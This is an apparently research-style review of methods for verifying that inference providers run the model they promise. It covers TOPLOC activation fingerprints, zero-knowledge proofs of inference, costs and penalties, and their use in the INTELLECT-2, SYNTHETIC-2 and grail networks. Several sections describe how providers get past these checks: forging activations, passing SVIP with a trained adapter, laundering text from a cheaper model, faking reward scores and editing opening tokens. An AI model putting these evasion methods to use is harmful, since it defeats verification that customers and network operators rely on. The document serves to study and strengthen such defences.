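No one appears to have published a test of a small model trained specifically to pass TOPLOC. Among other schemes, Liu's rejected every trained imitator, but an adapter could often pass SVIP's check after a few hundred prompts with the same secret. Anchuri and colleagues tested attacks that try to forge activations consistent with the promised weights. Forgery should be harder under their protocol than under TOPLOC because each of its checks follows a path through every layer.

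The successful attack on SVIP suggests that a provider can learn to pass a check that stays the same for long enough. TOPLOC has no secret to rotate, so a provider could collect as many training examples as it wanted by running the promised model itself.

### Prompts that make an honest provider fail

Conversely, a customer can exploit the tolerance by searching for prompts that make an honest provider exceed it. Ong and colleagues suggest that such a prompt might cause many near-cancellations early in the computation, and the resulting errors could then grow over a long answer.

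They raise this only as a possibility, but there is some evidence that prompts can magnify numerical differences. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* used crafted prompts to make different engines and GPUs give recognisably different answers at temperature 0. However, those differences were in the output text, and a TOPLOC verifier replays whatever text the provider sends. It is unclear whether a prompt could cause more than 38 exponent mismatches in an honest record.

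One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each answer. Ong and colleagues suggest this for fp8, where the verifier might have to predict from its own computation how unstable an answer will be. They haven't tested it against hostile prompts.

TAO's theoretical bounds already adapt to the input in this way. The bound for a sum is proportional to the total absolute value of its terms. For example, if two sums have the same number of terms and both equal 1, but the absolute values add up to 10 in the first and 10,000 in the second, the second gets a tolerance 1,000 times as wide. Rounding alone can't exceed the worst-case bound, whatever prompt the customer finds. But a bound loose enough to protect honest providers on every prompt also gives dishonest ones more freedom, and this one let through 6.4–12.6% of the attacks on Qwen3-8B.

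TAO's measured thresholds are fixed and come from 50 inputs per model. A test on 1,000 honest inputs per model raised no false disputes, but those inputs came from ordinary datasets, so the result doesn't cover adversarial prompts.

Another weakness of adaptive thresholds is that they give a cheating provider a reason to produce unstable text, since the provider writes the answer and unstable text gets a looser threshold. A verifier could instead keep the threshold fixed and replay each failed answer on a second type of GPU. If the verifier's two replays differ from each other as much as the provider's record differs from the first replay, the failure isn't good evidence of cheating. This adds one prefill pass per failed answer.

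### Defences and what they cost

Keeping the projection secret stops a provider from hiding a large error in a direction that the verifier doesn't measure. VeriAttn does this with secret vectors, and its checks are 11 to 20 times faster than recomputing the same steps in the TEE. However, the provider's server needs a TEE, and the vectors have to stay secret because VeriAttn reuses them throughout decode. Without a TEE, the verifier can reveal the projection late, but the provider then has to store 4 MB per 500-token answer. Neither method catches an error as small as the noise in an honest provider's results.

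Checking random positions forces a provider to keep its errors within the tolerance almost everywhere, but it rarely catches an error in a single place. On two language models, AFTUNE's recording slowed inference by 4–15% and used 0.8–3.8 MB of storage per request, and checking a request took 6–27 seconds. These measurements probably used bf16, the default in Jin and colleagues' tests. Recording in fp32 would need about twice the storage.

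Checking several layers makes imitation harder, because a forger has to produce plausible values throughout the model. *TensorCommitments* does this with less than 1% extra time. But schemes that check each block from its recorded input can let errors accumulate. If each of eight blocks is allowed an error of 1%, the final output could be off by 8% or more even though every block passes. The verifier can prevent this by also replaying the whole model from the prompt and comparing the final hidden states, which requires a full prefill pass.

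Higher precision reduces the noise itself. In fp32, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 280 GB instead of the 140 GB it takes in bf16, and decode would probably run at half the speed or less, since it depends mainly on how fast the GPU can move data. Few providers will accept that when many are switching to 8 bits to save money. When the provider and verifier have the same type of GPU, deterministic kernels add less overhead. Xin and colleagues' system reproduces bf16 results exactly for 4–17% more latency per token, so the verifier doesn't need a tolerance that an attacker could exploit.

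Pooling many answers catches a provider whose errors are consistently a little too large, but the verifier has to replay them all and reaches a verdict only after the customer has received them. Pooling also does little against a provider that alters one valuable answer and serves the rest honestly. Suppose that honest records average 2 mismatches, with a standard deviation of 3, and the provider pushes one record in 1,000 up to 35. The average over 1,000 records rises by only 0.03, while chance typically moves it by about 0.1. TOPLOC's limit of 38 would also let the altered record pass. To catch it, the verifier needs a stricter limit on single records, calibrated for the model and hardware.

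## What verification costs, compared with zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof of inference needs neither a tolerance nor a replay, but producing one takes the provider far longer than generating the answer. The provider first turns the model into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers, and publishes a commitment to the weights. After answering a prompt, it proves that the circuit, with the committed weights, produces that output from that prompt. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment in seconds, without the weights, and learns nothing about them beyond what the output reveals.

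Matrix multiplications fit easily into such a circuit. Functions like the exponentials in attention don't, and according to *Jolt Atlas* (2026) they are often the largest cost unless the provider uses a lookup argument, which shows that every value it used appears in a published table. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, designed a lookup argument for language models that can use all of a GPU's parallel cores. (They are a different team from SVIP's, despite the shared surnames.) The values *S*₁, *S*₂, … all appear in the table *T*₁, *T*₂, … exactly when there are counts *m*₁, *m*₂, … for which

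1/(*X* + *S*₁) + 1/(*X* + *S*₂) + … = *m*₁/(*X* + *T*₁) + *m*₂/(*X* + *T*₂) + …

holds for every *X*. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the provider used 2, 2 and 3. Both sides are then 2/(*X* + 2) + 1/(*X* + 3). If the provider had used 5, the left side would include 1/(*X* + 5), which no counts could produce on the right. The verifier tests the equation at one random *X*, where a false equation almost never holds. To check a function, the provider uses a table of input and output pairs.

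### Correcting the comparison with zkLLM

Ong and colleagues compare TOPLOC with zkLLM on Llama 2 13B. They report that TOPLOC takes 0.26 milliseconds and 8 bytes per token to record, and 81 milliseconds to validate, while zkLLM takes 986 seconds and 11 MB per token to commit, and 803 seconds to validate. They calculate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove with zkLLM and 18 days to validate.

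Sun, Li and Zhang measured 803 seconds to prove a whole sequence of 2,048 tokens on one A100, and 3.95 seconds to verify the proof. An answer of about 2,000 tokens therefore takes about 13 minutes to prove and 4 seconds to verify, so the estimates of 23 days and 18 days are too high by a factor of thousands. The 986 seconds and 11 MB in their measurements are for committing to the weights, which the provider does once per model.

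Karvonen and colleagues correctly describe the 803 seconds as the time to prove one forward pass, but then treat it as the time per token and repeat the 23-day figure. Anchuri and colleagues report 388 seconds to prove and 2.36 seconds to verify for Llama 2 7B, which confirms that the 803 seconds is for one forward pass.

One proof can cover a whole answer because, once the text exists, the model can compute its scores at every position together. This is also why a verifier can replay the answer in one pass. The proof must also show that the sampling rule picks each token from those scores. Sun, Li and Zhang's tests didn't include this step because they used existing web text, but it adds little computation. In *Sable*, a newer proof system, Solberg (2026) found that sampling 16 tokens at temperature 1.0 added 304 table lookups to about 108 billion.

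(Other systems may be much slower per token. Karvonen and colleagues put *ZKTorch* (2025), a general-purpose compiler that turns models into proofs, at about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B.)

Here is the comparison for 2,048 tokens on Llama 2 13B, assuming that the model generated all of them:

| Cost | zkLLM | TOPLOC | Ratio | Ratio from Ong and colleagues' figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
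| Provider's extra work | 803 s | 0.53 s | 1,500 | 3.8 million |
| Data sent to the verifier | 188 kB | 16.5 kB | 11 | 1.4 million |
| Verifier's work | 3.95 s | at least 0.17 s | at most 23 | 9,900 |

Sun, Li and Zhang report the zkLLM figures for the whole sequence. The first two TOPLOC figures follow from the recording time and record size that Ong and colleagues report. Their validation time of 81 milliseconds must come from a shorter text or a faster GPU, because a replay of this length on an A100 takes at least 0.17 seconds. A pass over 2,048 tokens takes about 53 trillion arithmetic operations on a model of this size, and an A100 performs at most 312 trillion a second.

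The costs of zkLLM and TOPLOC differ greatly for the provider, but they are closer for the verifier than one would expect from the ratio. zkLLM's verifier gains little from a GPU, while TOPLOC's needs a GPU large enough for the model. A GPU costs many times as much per hour as a CPU core, so verification may cost less with zkLLM.

### Proofs in 2026

Newer systems prove larger models in less time. The table includes Solberg's figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic (not Song's FlashProve-Next).

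| System | Model | Text | GPU | Proving | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 2,048 tokens | A100 | 803 s | 3.95 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401B (16B used per token) | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | H100 | 223 s for all 24 | — |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 18.8 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 40.2 s |
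| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 20.2 s |

Per parameter and token, Sable's proofs of Qwen2.5-32B take 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM's. Part of the gain comes from Sable's newer GPU, which has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's A100 and a higher clock speed. Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, and they are larger: its proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB, while zkLLM's proof for 2,048 tokens is 188 kB.

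Another part comes from using smaller numbers. Sable computes modulo a 31-bit prime, so each number fits in a single machine word, whereas zkLLM's numbers have about 255 bits. A small modulus makes it easier to cheat, because totals can wrap around. Modulo 31, for example, a total of 38 looks the same as 7. Sable's proof must therefore show that every total stays below the prime.

The ratio of proving time to replay time is a fairer measure of progress, because faster hardware speeds up both. If an A100 runs at half its peak speed, it replays zkLLM's 2,048 tokens in about a third of a second, so the proof takes as long as 2,400 replays. On Solberg's GPU, the SGLang engine prefills 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 0.72 seconds in bf16, so a Sable proof takes as long as about 130 replays. By this measure, the gap has shrunk nearly twentyfold in two and a half years. Song puts FlashProve's proving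 time per GPU at 71 to 93 times the prefill time of an fp8 deployment on eight H100s.

Solberg's own headline figure is lower, with proving taking 41 to 50 times as long as inference. The baseline is Solberg's serving engine, which takes nearly twice as long as SGLang to prefill in bf16, and the comparison includes decoding 16 tokens.

Commercial claims are harder to assess. Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, says it has made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a web post by noze from the same month, reports that Attestable describes its benchmarks as alpha results from a single H100, with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

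### What the extra cost buys

A zero-knowledge proof rules out any deviation from the committed computation, however small. Solberg calculates that a forgery has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The check has no tolerance threshold, so a lightly fine-tuned model or a prompt with one name changed fails just as an unrelated model does.

A zero-knowledge proof guarantees only the statement that the provider proves. Sable's statement includes every generated token, the random seed and the rule for when to stop, so a provider can't pass off text from a cheaper model as the promised model's output. FlashProve's default proof checks a single token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but by a looser rule than requiring the top choice each time. FlashProve doesn't check sampling or detect when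 the provider has cut an answer short.

The guarantee also depends on every constraint in the circuit being correct. Solberg tried a forgery that changed every token a small test model generated. Sable rejected it, but would have accepted it if one bound on the size of a number had been four times looser.

Unlike a fingerprint, an exact proof that covers the sampling doesn't require the provider to record or commit to anything while generating the answer. A provider that returned a wrong answer can't prove it correct later, however much it computes. A verifier can therefore ask for proofs of a random 1% of answers after they are returned.

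The second benefit of zero-knowledge proofs is that they can keep the model's weights private. In a fingerprinting scheme, the verifier needs a copy of the model, which a company with a closed model will give only to a trusted auditor, if anyone. zkLLM and FlashProve hide the weights, but Sable doesn't. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal them, and an audit of 10,000 answers a day would produce that many in two days. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for open-weight models.

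For a closed model, the proof shows that the provider used the weights it committed to, but not that those weights belong to the model it advertises. The provider could commit to a smaller model from the start. With open weights, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published files and compare.

The third benefit is that checking needs no GPU. One CPU core verifies a Sable proof of a 32-billion-parameter model in 19 seconds, and any number of outsiders can check the same proof.

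### The proved model is not the served one

Circuits work with whole numbers, so the provider has to replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with fixed-point arithmetic. zkLLM multiplies every number by 65,536 and rounds it. This does little harm on average. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.520 to 6.528 for Llama 2 13B.

A small average error still changes individual tokens. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks a different top token from the bf16 model at 13.7% of positions in a standard test text. For FlashProve's integer model and its 16-bit original, the top tokens differ at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. The rates may be lower in real answers, because models often assign higher probabilities to text they generated than to other text, but a long answer would almost never be identical to the original model's.

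To prove its answers, a provider has to serve the integer model instead of the bf16 model. Ong and colleagues list zkLLM as rejecting 100% of honest runs on nondeterministic hardware. That is roughly right if the provider serves the bf16 model and tries to prove the integer model, but it is wrong if the provider serves the integer model, because adding integers gives the same result in any order.

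Song adds that failed proofs can leak information. If a provider can prove only some answers, which proofs fail depends on hidden activations, and a customer can learn about those activations by sending enough queries. Song's design avoids the integer model by checking samples of the original floating-point computation, so the check must again allow a tolerance.

Customers also get a slightly worse model. Sable's integer version scores 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 83.2% for bf16 and 83.0% for fp8. It agrees with bf16 86.3% of the time, compared with 95.5% for fp8. A customer who wants a proof must therefore accept a larger change to the model than the fp8 quantisation that fingerprints are meant to detect, although the provider discloses the change to integers.

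Serving an integer model would make fingerprints unnecessary too. A verifier with the weights could replay the answer on any type of GPU and compare cryptographic hashes, since an exact implementation produces the same bits on all of them. Solberg's engine prefills 4,096 tokens in about 1.3 seconds, a seventieth of the time a proof takes. A proof is worth the extra time mainly when the verifier has no weights or no GPU, or when outsiders need to check the result.

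### The bill for replaying 1% of traffic

Replaying 1% of answers takes well under 1% of the compute needed to serve them all, because a replay is the same prefill pass that a provider needs for laundering.

If prefill is 3 to 5 times as fast as decode, the replays add 0.2–0.33% to the serving cost for very short prompts and 0.73–0.85% for prompts ten times as long as the answer.

Solberg's measurements make it possible to put this in dollars. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, answers of 512 and batches of 32, SGLang spends 2.6 seconds of GPU time on each answer from Qwen2.5-32B in bf16. Replaying one takes about 0.8 seconds. (Prefill is 21 times as fast as decode here, partly because the GPU has too little memory for larger batches.) The table shows the daily cost for a million answers at $2.50 per GPU-hour, assuming that proving time grows in proportion to length:

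| Work | Cost per day | Share of serving cost |
|---|---|---|
| Serving all answers | $1,800 | 100% |
| Replaying 1% | $6 | 0.3% |
| Replaying all | $570 | 31% |
| Proving 1% with Sable | $720 | 40% |
| Proving all with Sable | $72,000 | 4,000% |

Proving four answers together would cut the figures in the last two rows by about a third. Sending the proofs for 1% of answers would also require transferring about 1.4 terabytes a day.

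The $6 covers only the replays and leaves out two larger costs. The verifier needs a GPU that holds the model, and renting one all day costs $60, though the replays use it for little more than two hours. The provider also has to record every answer, not only the 1% that the verifier checks. At TOPLOC's 0.26 milliseconds per token, recording 512 tokens takes 0.13 seconds, or 5% of the serving time. This would cost about $90 a day if the GPU had to wait, but the real cost is probably lower because a CPU can fit the polynomials while the GPU continues.

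A 1% sample is enough to catch a provider that cheats regularly. If the provider substitutes a cheaper model on 1 answer in 1,000, the day's 10,000 replays will include about ten of those answers, and the chance that they include none is about 1 in 20,000. But if a provider alters a single valuable answer, there is a 99% chance that the sample misses it, whether the verifier uses replays or proofs. Deterring that kind of cheating depends on the penalty.

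## Use in decentralised inference and training

### How large the penalty has to be

A cheating provider saves money on every request, but it risks a penalty only when the verifier checks one. Let *s* be the saving per request, *c* the share of requests that the verifier checks, *d* the probability that a check detects the cheating, and *P* the penalty. Cheating doesn't pay if

*c* × *d* × *P* > *s*.

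In the last section's example, serving one answer from Qwen2.5-32B cost about $0.0018. Suppose a smaller model halves that cost, so *s* is $0.0009. If the verifier checks 1% of answers and detects 90% of substitutions, the penalty has to exceed 0.0009/(0.01 × 0.9), or $0.10. A refund wouldn't be enough, since the customer may have paid only $0.002 for the answer.

If the detection rate were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $0.90. Activation checks hardly ever detect laundering, so no realistic penalty would deter it unless the verifier also checks the tokens. If a provider could gain $1,000 by altering one answer, a 1% check rate would deter it only if the penalty exceeded $111,000.

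A network of strangers may have no way to collect such a penalty. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, suggest holding back each payment for a week and confiscating all the held payments if a check fails. After its first week, a provider that serves 2,000 requests a day has about 14,000 payments at stake. If each check catches cheating 90% of the time, checking 1 request in 12,600 is enough to remove the gain from cheating, even if cheating saves the full price of a request. A new provider has nothing at stake yet, so the verifier checks its first requests much more often. With a safety factor of 2, Lin and Zhang calculate that this takes about 21 replays before a full week's payments have built up.

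Honest providers also risk losing those payments. If a check wrongly fails an honest answer with probability *f*, an honest provider loses *c* × *f* × *P* per request on average. Lin and Zhang assume that honest providers will accept losing at most 1% of their income this way. If cheating saves the full price, the penalty can deter it and keep honest providers' losses within that limit only when *f*/*d* is at most 1%. Checking more often or raising the penalty doesn't help, because honest and dishonest providers' losses grow in the same proportion.

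Some of the schemes described earlier don't meet this condition. SVIP wrongly rejects 3.49% of honest answers on average, and even a detector that catches every substitution only just meets the condition if its false positive rate is 1%. The limit is looser when cheating saves less, rising to 3% if it saves a third of the price. Appeals can also lower *f*. But the condition comes from a model in which providers care only about their average profit, not from data on how they behave.

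### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect tested TOPLOC in practice in April and May 2025, when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2, partly on other people's GPUs. Anyone could join, and according to the company's *INTELLECT-2* launch announcement, a machine with four RTX 3090s, an older consumer graphics card, was enough.

The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Here the problems were in mathematics and programming. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, the technical report, put the computation for generating attempts at about 4.5 times that for training on them. Outside providers did the generating, while the training servers and verifiers were machines that the company trusted. The process worked as follows:

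1. The provider downloads the latest weights and compares their SHA-256 digest with the one from the training servers.
2. It generates answers in bf16 and makes a TOPLOC record for each.
3. It uploads the answers and records, and an entry on a blockchain alerts the verifiers.
4. A verifier replays a random subset of the answers and compares the hidden states with the records.
5. The training servers use the files that pass. If a file fails, the network fines the provider and removes it from the pool.

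Recording slowed generation by about 1%, because the CPU built the records while the GPU kept generating. Verification usually took less than a minute, compared with an average of 14 minutes to send each new set of weights to all the providers.

The verifiers also checked several things that a TOPLOC record can't show. A provider might cut long answers short to save compute, so every answer had to either reach the maximum length or finish with the model's end-of-text token at a point where the model gave that token a probability above 0.1. A provider could still stop early wherever the probability exceeded 0.1. An honest provider could also fail the check, because if the end token has a probability of 0.05 at some point, correct sampling will stop there one time in 20.

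To detect laundering, the verifiers looked at the probabilities that the promised model gave to the chosen tokens. Most of these are near 1 when the promised model generated the text, but text from a smaller model produces a second cluster near 0. Jaghouar and colleagues give no threshold or error rate for this check. It probably misses a 4-bit copy of the promised model, because Karvonen and colleagues found that text from such a copy was only slightly less likely than text from the promised model itself.

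Providers couldn't choose easy problems, because a formula assigned problems based on the provider's address, the training step and the number of files the provider had already submitted. Verifiers could repeat the calculation. But none of the checks fixed the random seed used to sample tokens, so a provider could generate several answers to the same problem and submit the one it preferred.

The largest gap in verification was that providers ran the scoring programs themselves, and verifiers checked only that the reported scores fell within set limits. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, before an adjustment for length, so a provider could report 1 for a wrong answer and stay within the limits. The checks that Jaghouar and colleagues describe don't include recomputing the score. Recomputing it would have been simple for the mathematics problems, since the verifier already had the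 answer.

Neither Jaghouar and colleagues nor Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) gives the number of files that failed, the size of the fine, or the share of answers that the verifiers replayed. The run therefore shows that TOPLOC is fast enough for live training, but not that it caught or deterred anyone. Few contributors may have tried to cheat. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors of computing power, and two of their usernames match names in the report's author list.

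### SYNTHETIC-2 and TOPLOC v2

A larger run followed in July 2025. In three days, 1,253 GPUs generated four million worked solutions for training other models, according to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025). Nearly 60% of the GPUs were H100s and H200s in eight-GPU servers, and many of the rest were consumer cards.

The largest model in the run, DeepSeek-R1-0528, is too big for most single machines, so the company divided its layers among several. Each machine ran one group of layers, called a stage, and sent the resulting hidden states to the next. The operator of any machine could cheat, and the resulting errors would pass through all the later stages.

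In one of its three changes, TOPLOC v2 had verifiers start by checking only the last stage's output. The final hidden states depend on every layer, so if they match the verifier's replay, the verifier accepts the whole group's work. This takes one comparison per record instead of one per stage.

When that comparison failed, the verifiers replayed the pipeline stage by stage to find the first machine whose output was wrong. Suppose the second of four machines uses quantised weights. The outputs of machines 2, 3 and 4 will all differ from those of an honest run, but machines 3 and 4 processed their inputs correctly, so the network fines only machine 2. Without the replay, the network would have to punish the whole group or nobody. As in *TAO*, the verifiers need evidence of what each machine received and sent, or machine 2 could claim that machine 3 altered its output.

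Prime Intellect also added Gumbel-based proofs that providers had followed the sampling rule. These presumably work like Token-DiFR, which recomputes each token from a shared random seed. If the provider can't choose the seed, they would close two gaps in INTELLECT-2's checks, laundering and the freedom to pick among several answers. The company said a paper on them was "coming soon" but gave no results.

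Checking a whole pipeline by the output of its last stage can miss changes that fall within the tolerance. If only one of eight machines quantises its layers, the final hidden states will probably change less than if all eight did, so the cheating is harder to detect, even though that machine saves just as much on its own share of the work.

Prime Intellect reports 37 fines over the four million samples and calls this a false positive rate of 0.000925%. That figure is correct only if all 37 fines were mistakes, which would mean that TOPLOC led to no fines for actual cheating during the run. If some of the fined providers did cheat, the false positive rate was lower. The company doesn't explain how it decided that the fines were mistakes, and it doesn't estimate how many cheats went undetected.

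The rate also depends on how many samples the verifiers checked. If they checked all four million, the result is much stronger evidence than Ong and colleagues' original test, which could show only that fewer than about 0.75% of honest answers fail. If they checked 1%, the rate per check was 0.09%, a hundred times as high but still well within Lin and Zhang's limit.

The rate looks less reassuring for the people who run the machines. The 92 eight-GPU servers held 736 of the GPUs, so at most 609 machines took part. If each fine went to a different machine, the network wrongly fined at least 6% of the machines in three days.

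### Cheating on a live network

The most direct public evidence of cheating comes from grail, another network that trains a model on outsiders' text. As templarresearch describes in *grail-v0*, it runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants. Wang and colleagues point out that payment gives providers in such open networks a motive to skip the work or do a cheaper version of it.

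Grail's fingerprint is modelled on TOPLOC. For each token that the verifier checks, the provider takes the 32 largest entries of the hidden state, rounds each to one of 16 sizes on a logarithmic scale, and keeps its sign. It then multiplies these values by random whole numbers and adds the results into a four-byte number. The verifier accepts a small difference between this number and its own, and allows slightly more at later tokens because numerical error builds up.

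The verifier checks 16 tokens per answer, and templarresearch calculates that a forger would succeed about once in 2¹⁴⁸ attempts. The calculation assumes the forger picks numbers at random from the whole possible range. A provider with a quantised copy of the model can succeed much more often, since its hidden states are close to the correct ones.

The early deployment exposed two attacks on the text itself, neither of which required forging fingerprints. One was laundering. In the other, providers changed the first few tokens of an answer to reveal the solution, which made the model stop reasoning through the problem. Training on such text would have taught the model being trained to skip its reasoning too.

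The developers responded by checking how probable each token is under the correct model. They tried several statistics, including one that detects two clusters of probabilities, the pattern that INTELLECT-2's verifiers checked for. Most were too noisy or varied too much between prompts. The best was the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, the value that a tenth of them fall below. The verifier calculates it over the whole answer to detect a different model and over the opening tokens to detect edits there. Unlike INTELLECT-2's verifiers, grail's also recompute the scores.

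The network immediately bans a provider for about two hours if one of its fingerprints fails. Templarresearch says false positives are "essentially nonexistent" for this check, but gives no count. The token check sometimes fails honest providers, so it leads to a ban only if many of a provider's answers fail.

A two-hour ban is a mild penalty. Grail works in periods of about six minutes, so a ban costs a provider the income from about 20 periods. If cheating raises that income by 50% per period, it is profitable unless the chance of detection exceeds 2.5% per period. A provider that can return sooner under a new name loses even less.

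### Use in 2026

It is unclear whether Prime Intellect still uses TOPLOC. Inference verification is missing from the opening feature list of *PRIME-RL*, the company's current training software, and from the product list Intel Capital published when it invested in the company in 2026. Both lists are short summaries, so the omissions are weak evidence that Prime Intellect has stopped using TOPLOC. A company that trains on machines it controls would have little need for it.

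Other networks use related checks. Singh and colleagues wrote that inference.net had run a decentralised network for 18 months when it published LOGIC in November 2025. Ambient's *Proof of Logits* describes a blockchain network that hashes the model's raw token scores and spot-checks them. Lin and Zhang present an early live network called BeeNet and list activation fingerprints among the possible ways to judge sampled text from mixed hardware. None of these sources gives an independent count of cheats caught or honest providers punished.

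### What outsiders can check on their own

Customers of an ordinary commercial service usually can't get fingerprints, but they can check an open-weight model at temperature 0, as Karvonen and colleagues did in their audit of five Llama 3.1 8B services. This test doesn't require the provider's help, and it would also catch laundering on the requests it covers.

The older prompt template at Cerebras and DeepInfra would have raised their scores even if their weights were perfect copies. A chat service wraps each customer's message in a template, which marks who is speaking and often adds a default system prompt. A different template changes the text the model receives, which changes its token scores. The verifier would measure a similar change if the provider had added a hidden instruction.

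Karvonen and colleagues didn't measure how much of the divergence came from the template. An auditor could measure this by replaying the same answers with the older template. If the score fell to the level of the bf16 reference, the template would explain all of the divergence. Any divergence still above that level would need another explanation.

A provider can see the temperature in each request, so it could still pass the audit by serving the promised model only at temperature 0. This would cost little if most customers use higher temperatures. The audit is therefore better at finding honest mistakes than at catching a dishonest provider that expects it.

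Karvonen and colleagues describe two existing tests that work at higher temperatures without a shared seed. One measures how much the text of a set of answers from the service differs from that of a set from a trusted copy. The other ranks the service's answer to each prompt against trusted answers, usually 100 of them. If both models are the same, every rank is equally likely. These tests are harder for a provider to single out, but they need many samples, and the ranking test can't reliably distinguish an 8-bit model from the original.

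### What the verifier needs

A replay-based check requires the agreed weights, so for a closed model, only the owner or an auditor the owner trusts can run the check. The owner might use it to check its own servers or a cloud company that runs the model on its behalf.

The verifier also needs the complete prompt, including any system prompt, so customers' private text must be available for checking. Lin and Zhang propose restricting access to this text until the dispute period ends, then deleting it. They would also have the parties agree in advance on the digest of the weights, the software, the sampling settings, the permitted hardware, the comparison method and the appeals process.

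INTELLECT-2's weights changed at every training step, so a verifier with weights from the wrong step could have rejected honest work. The SHA-256 digests helped prevent this.

A pass shows only that the output is consistent with the verifier's copy of the model. Every check will pass even if someone tampers with the weights before both the provider and the verifier download them, or if both use a model that no regulator or safety team has approved. A customer who wants an approved model has to get its digest from whoever approved it and compare it with the digest of the verifier's copy.
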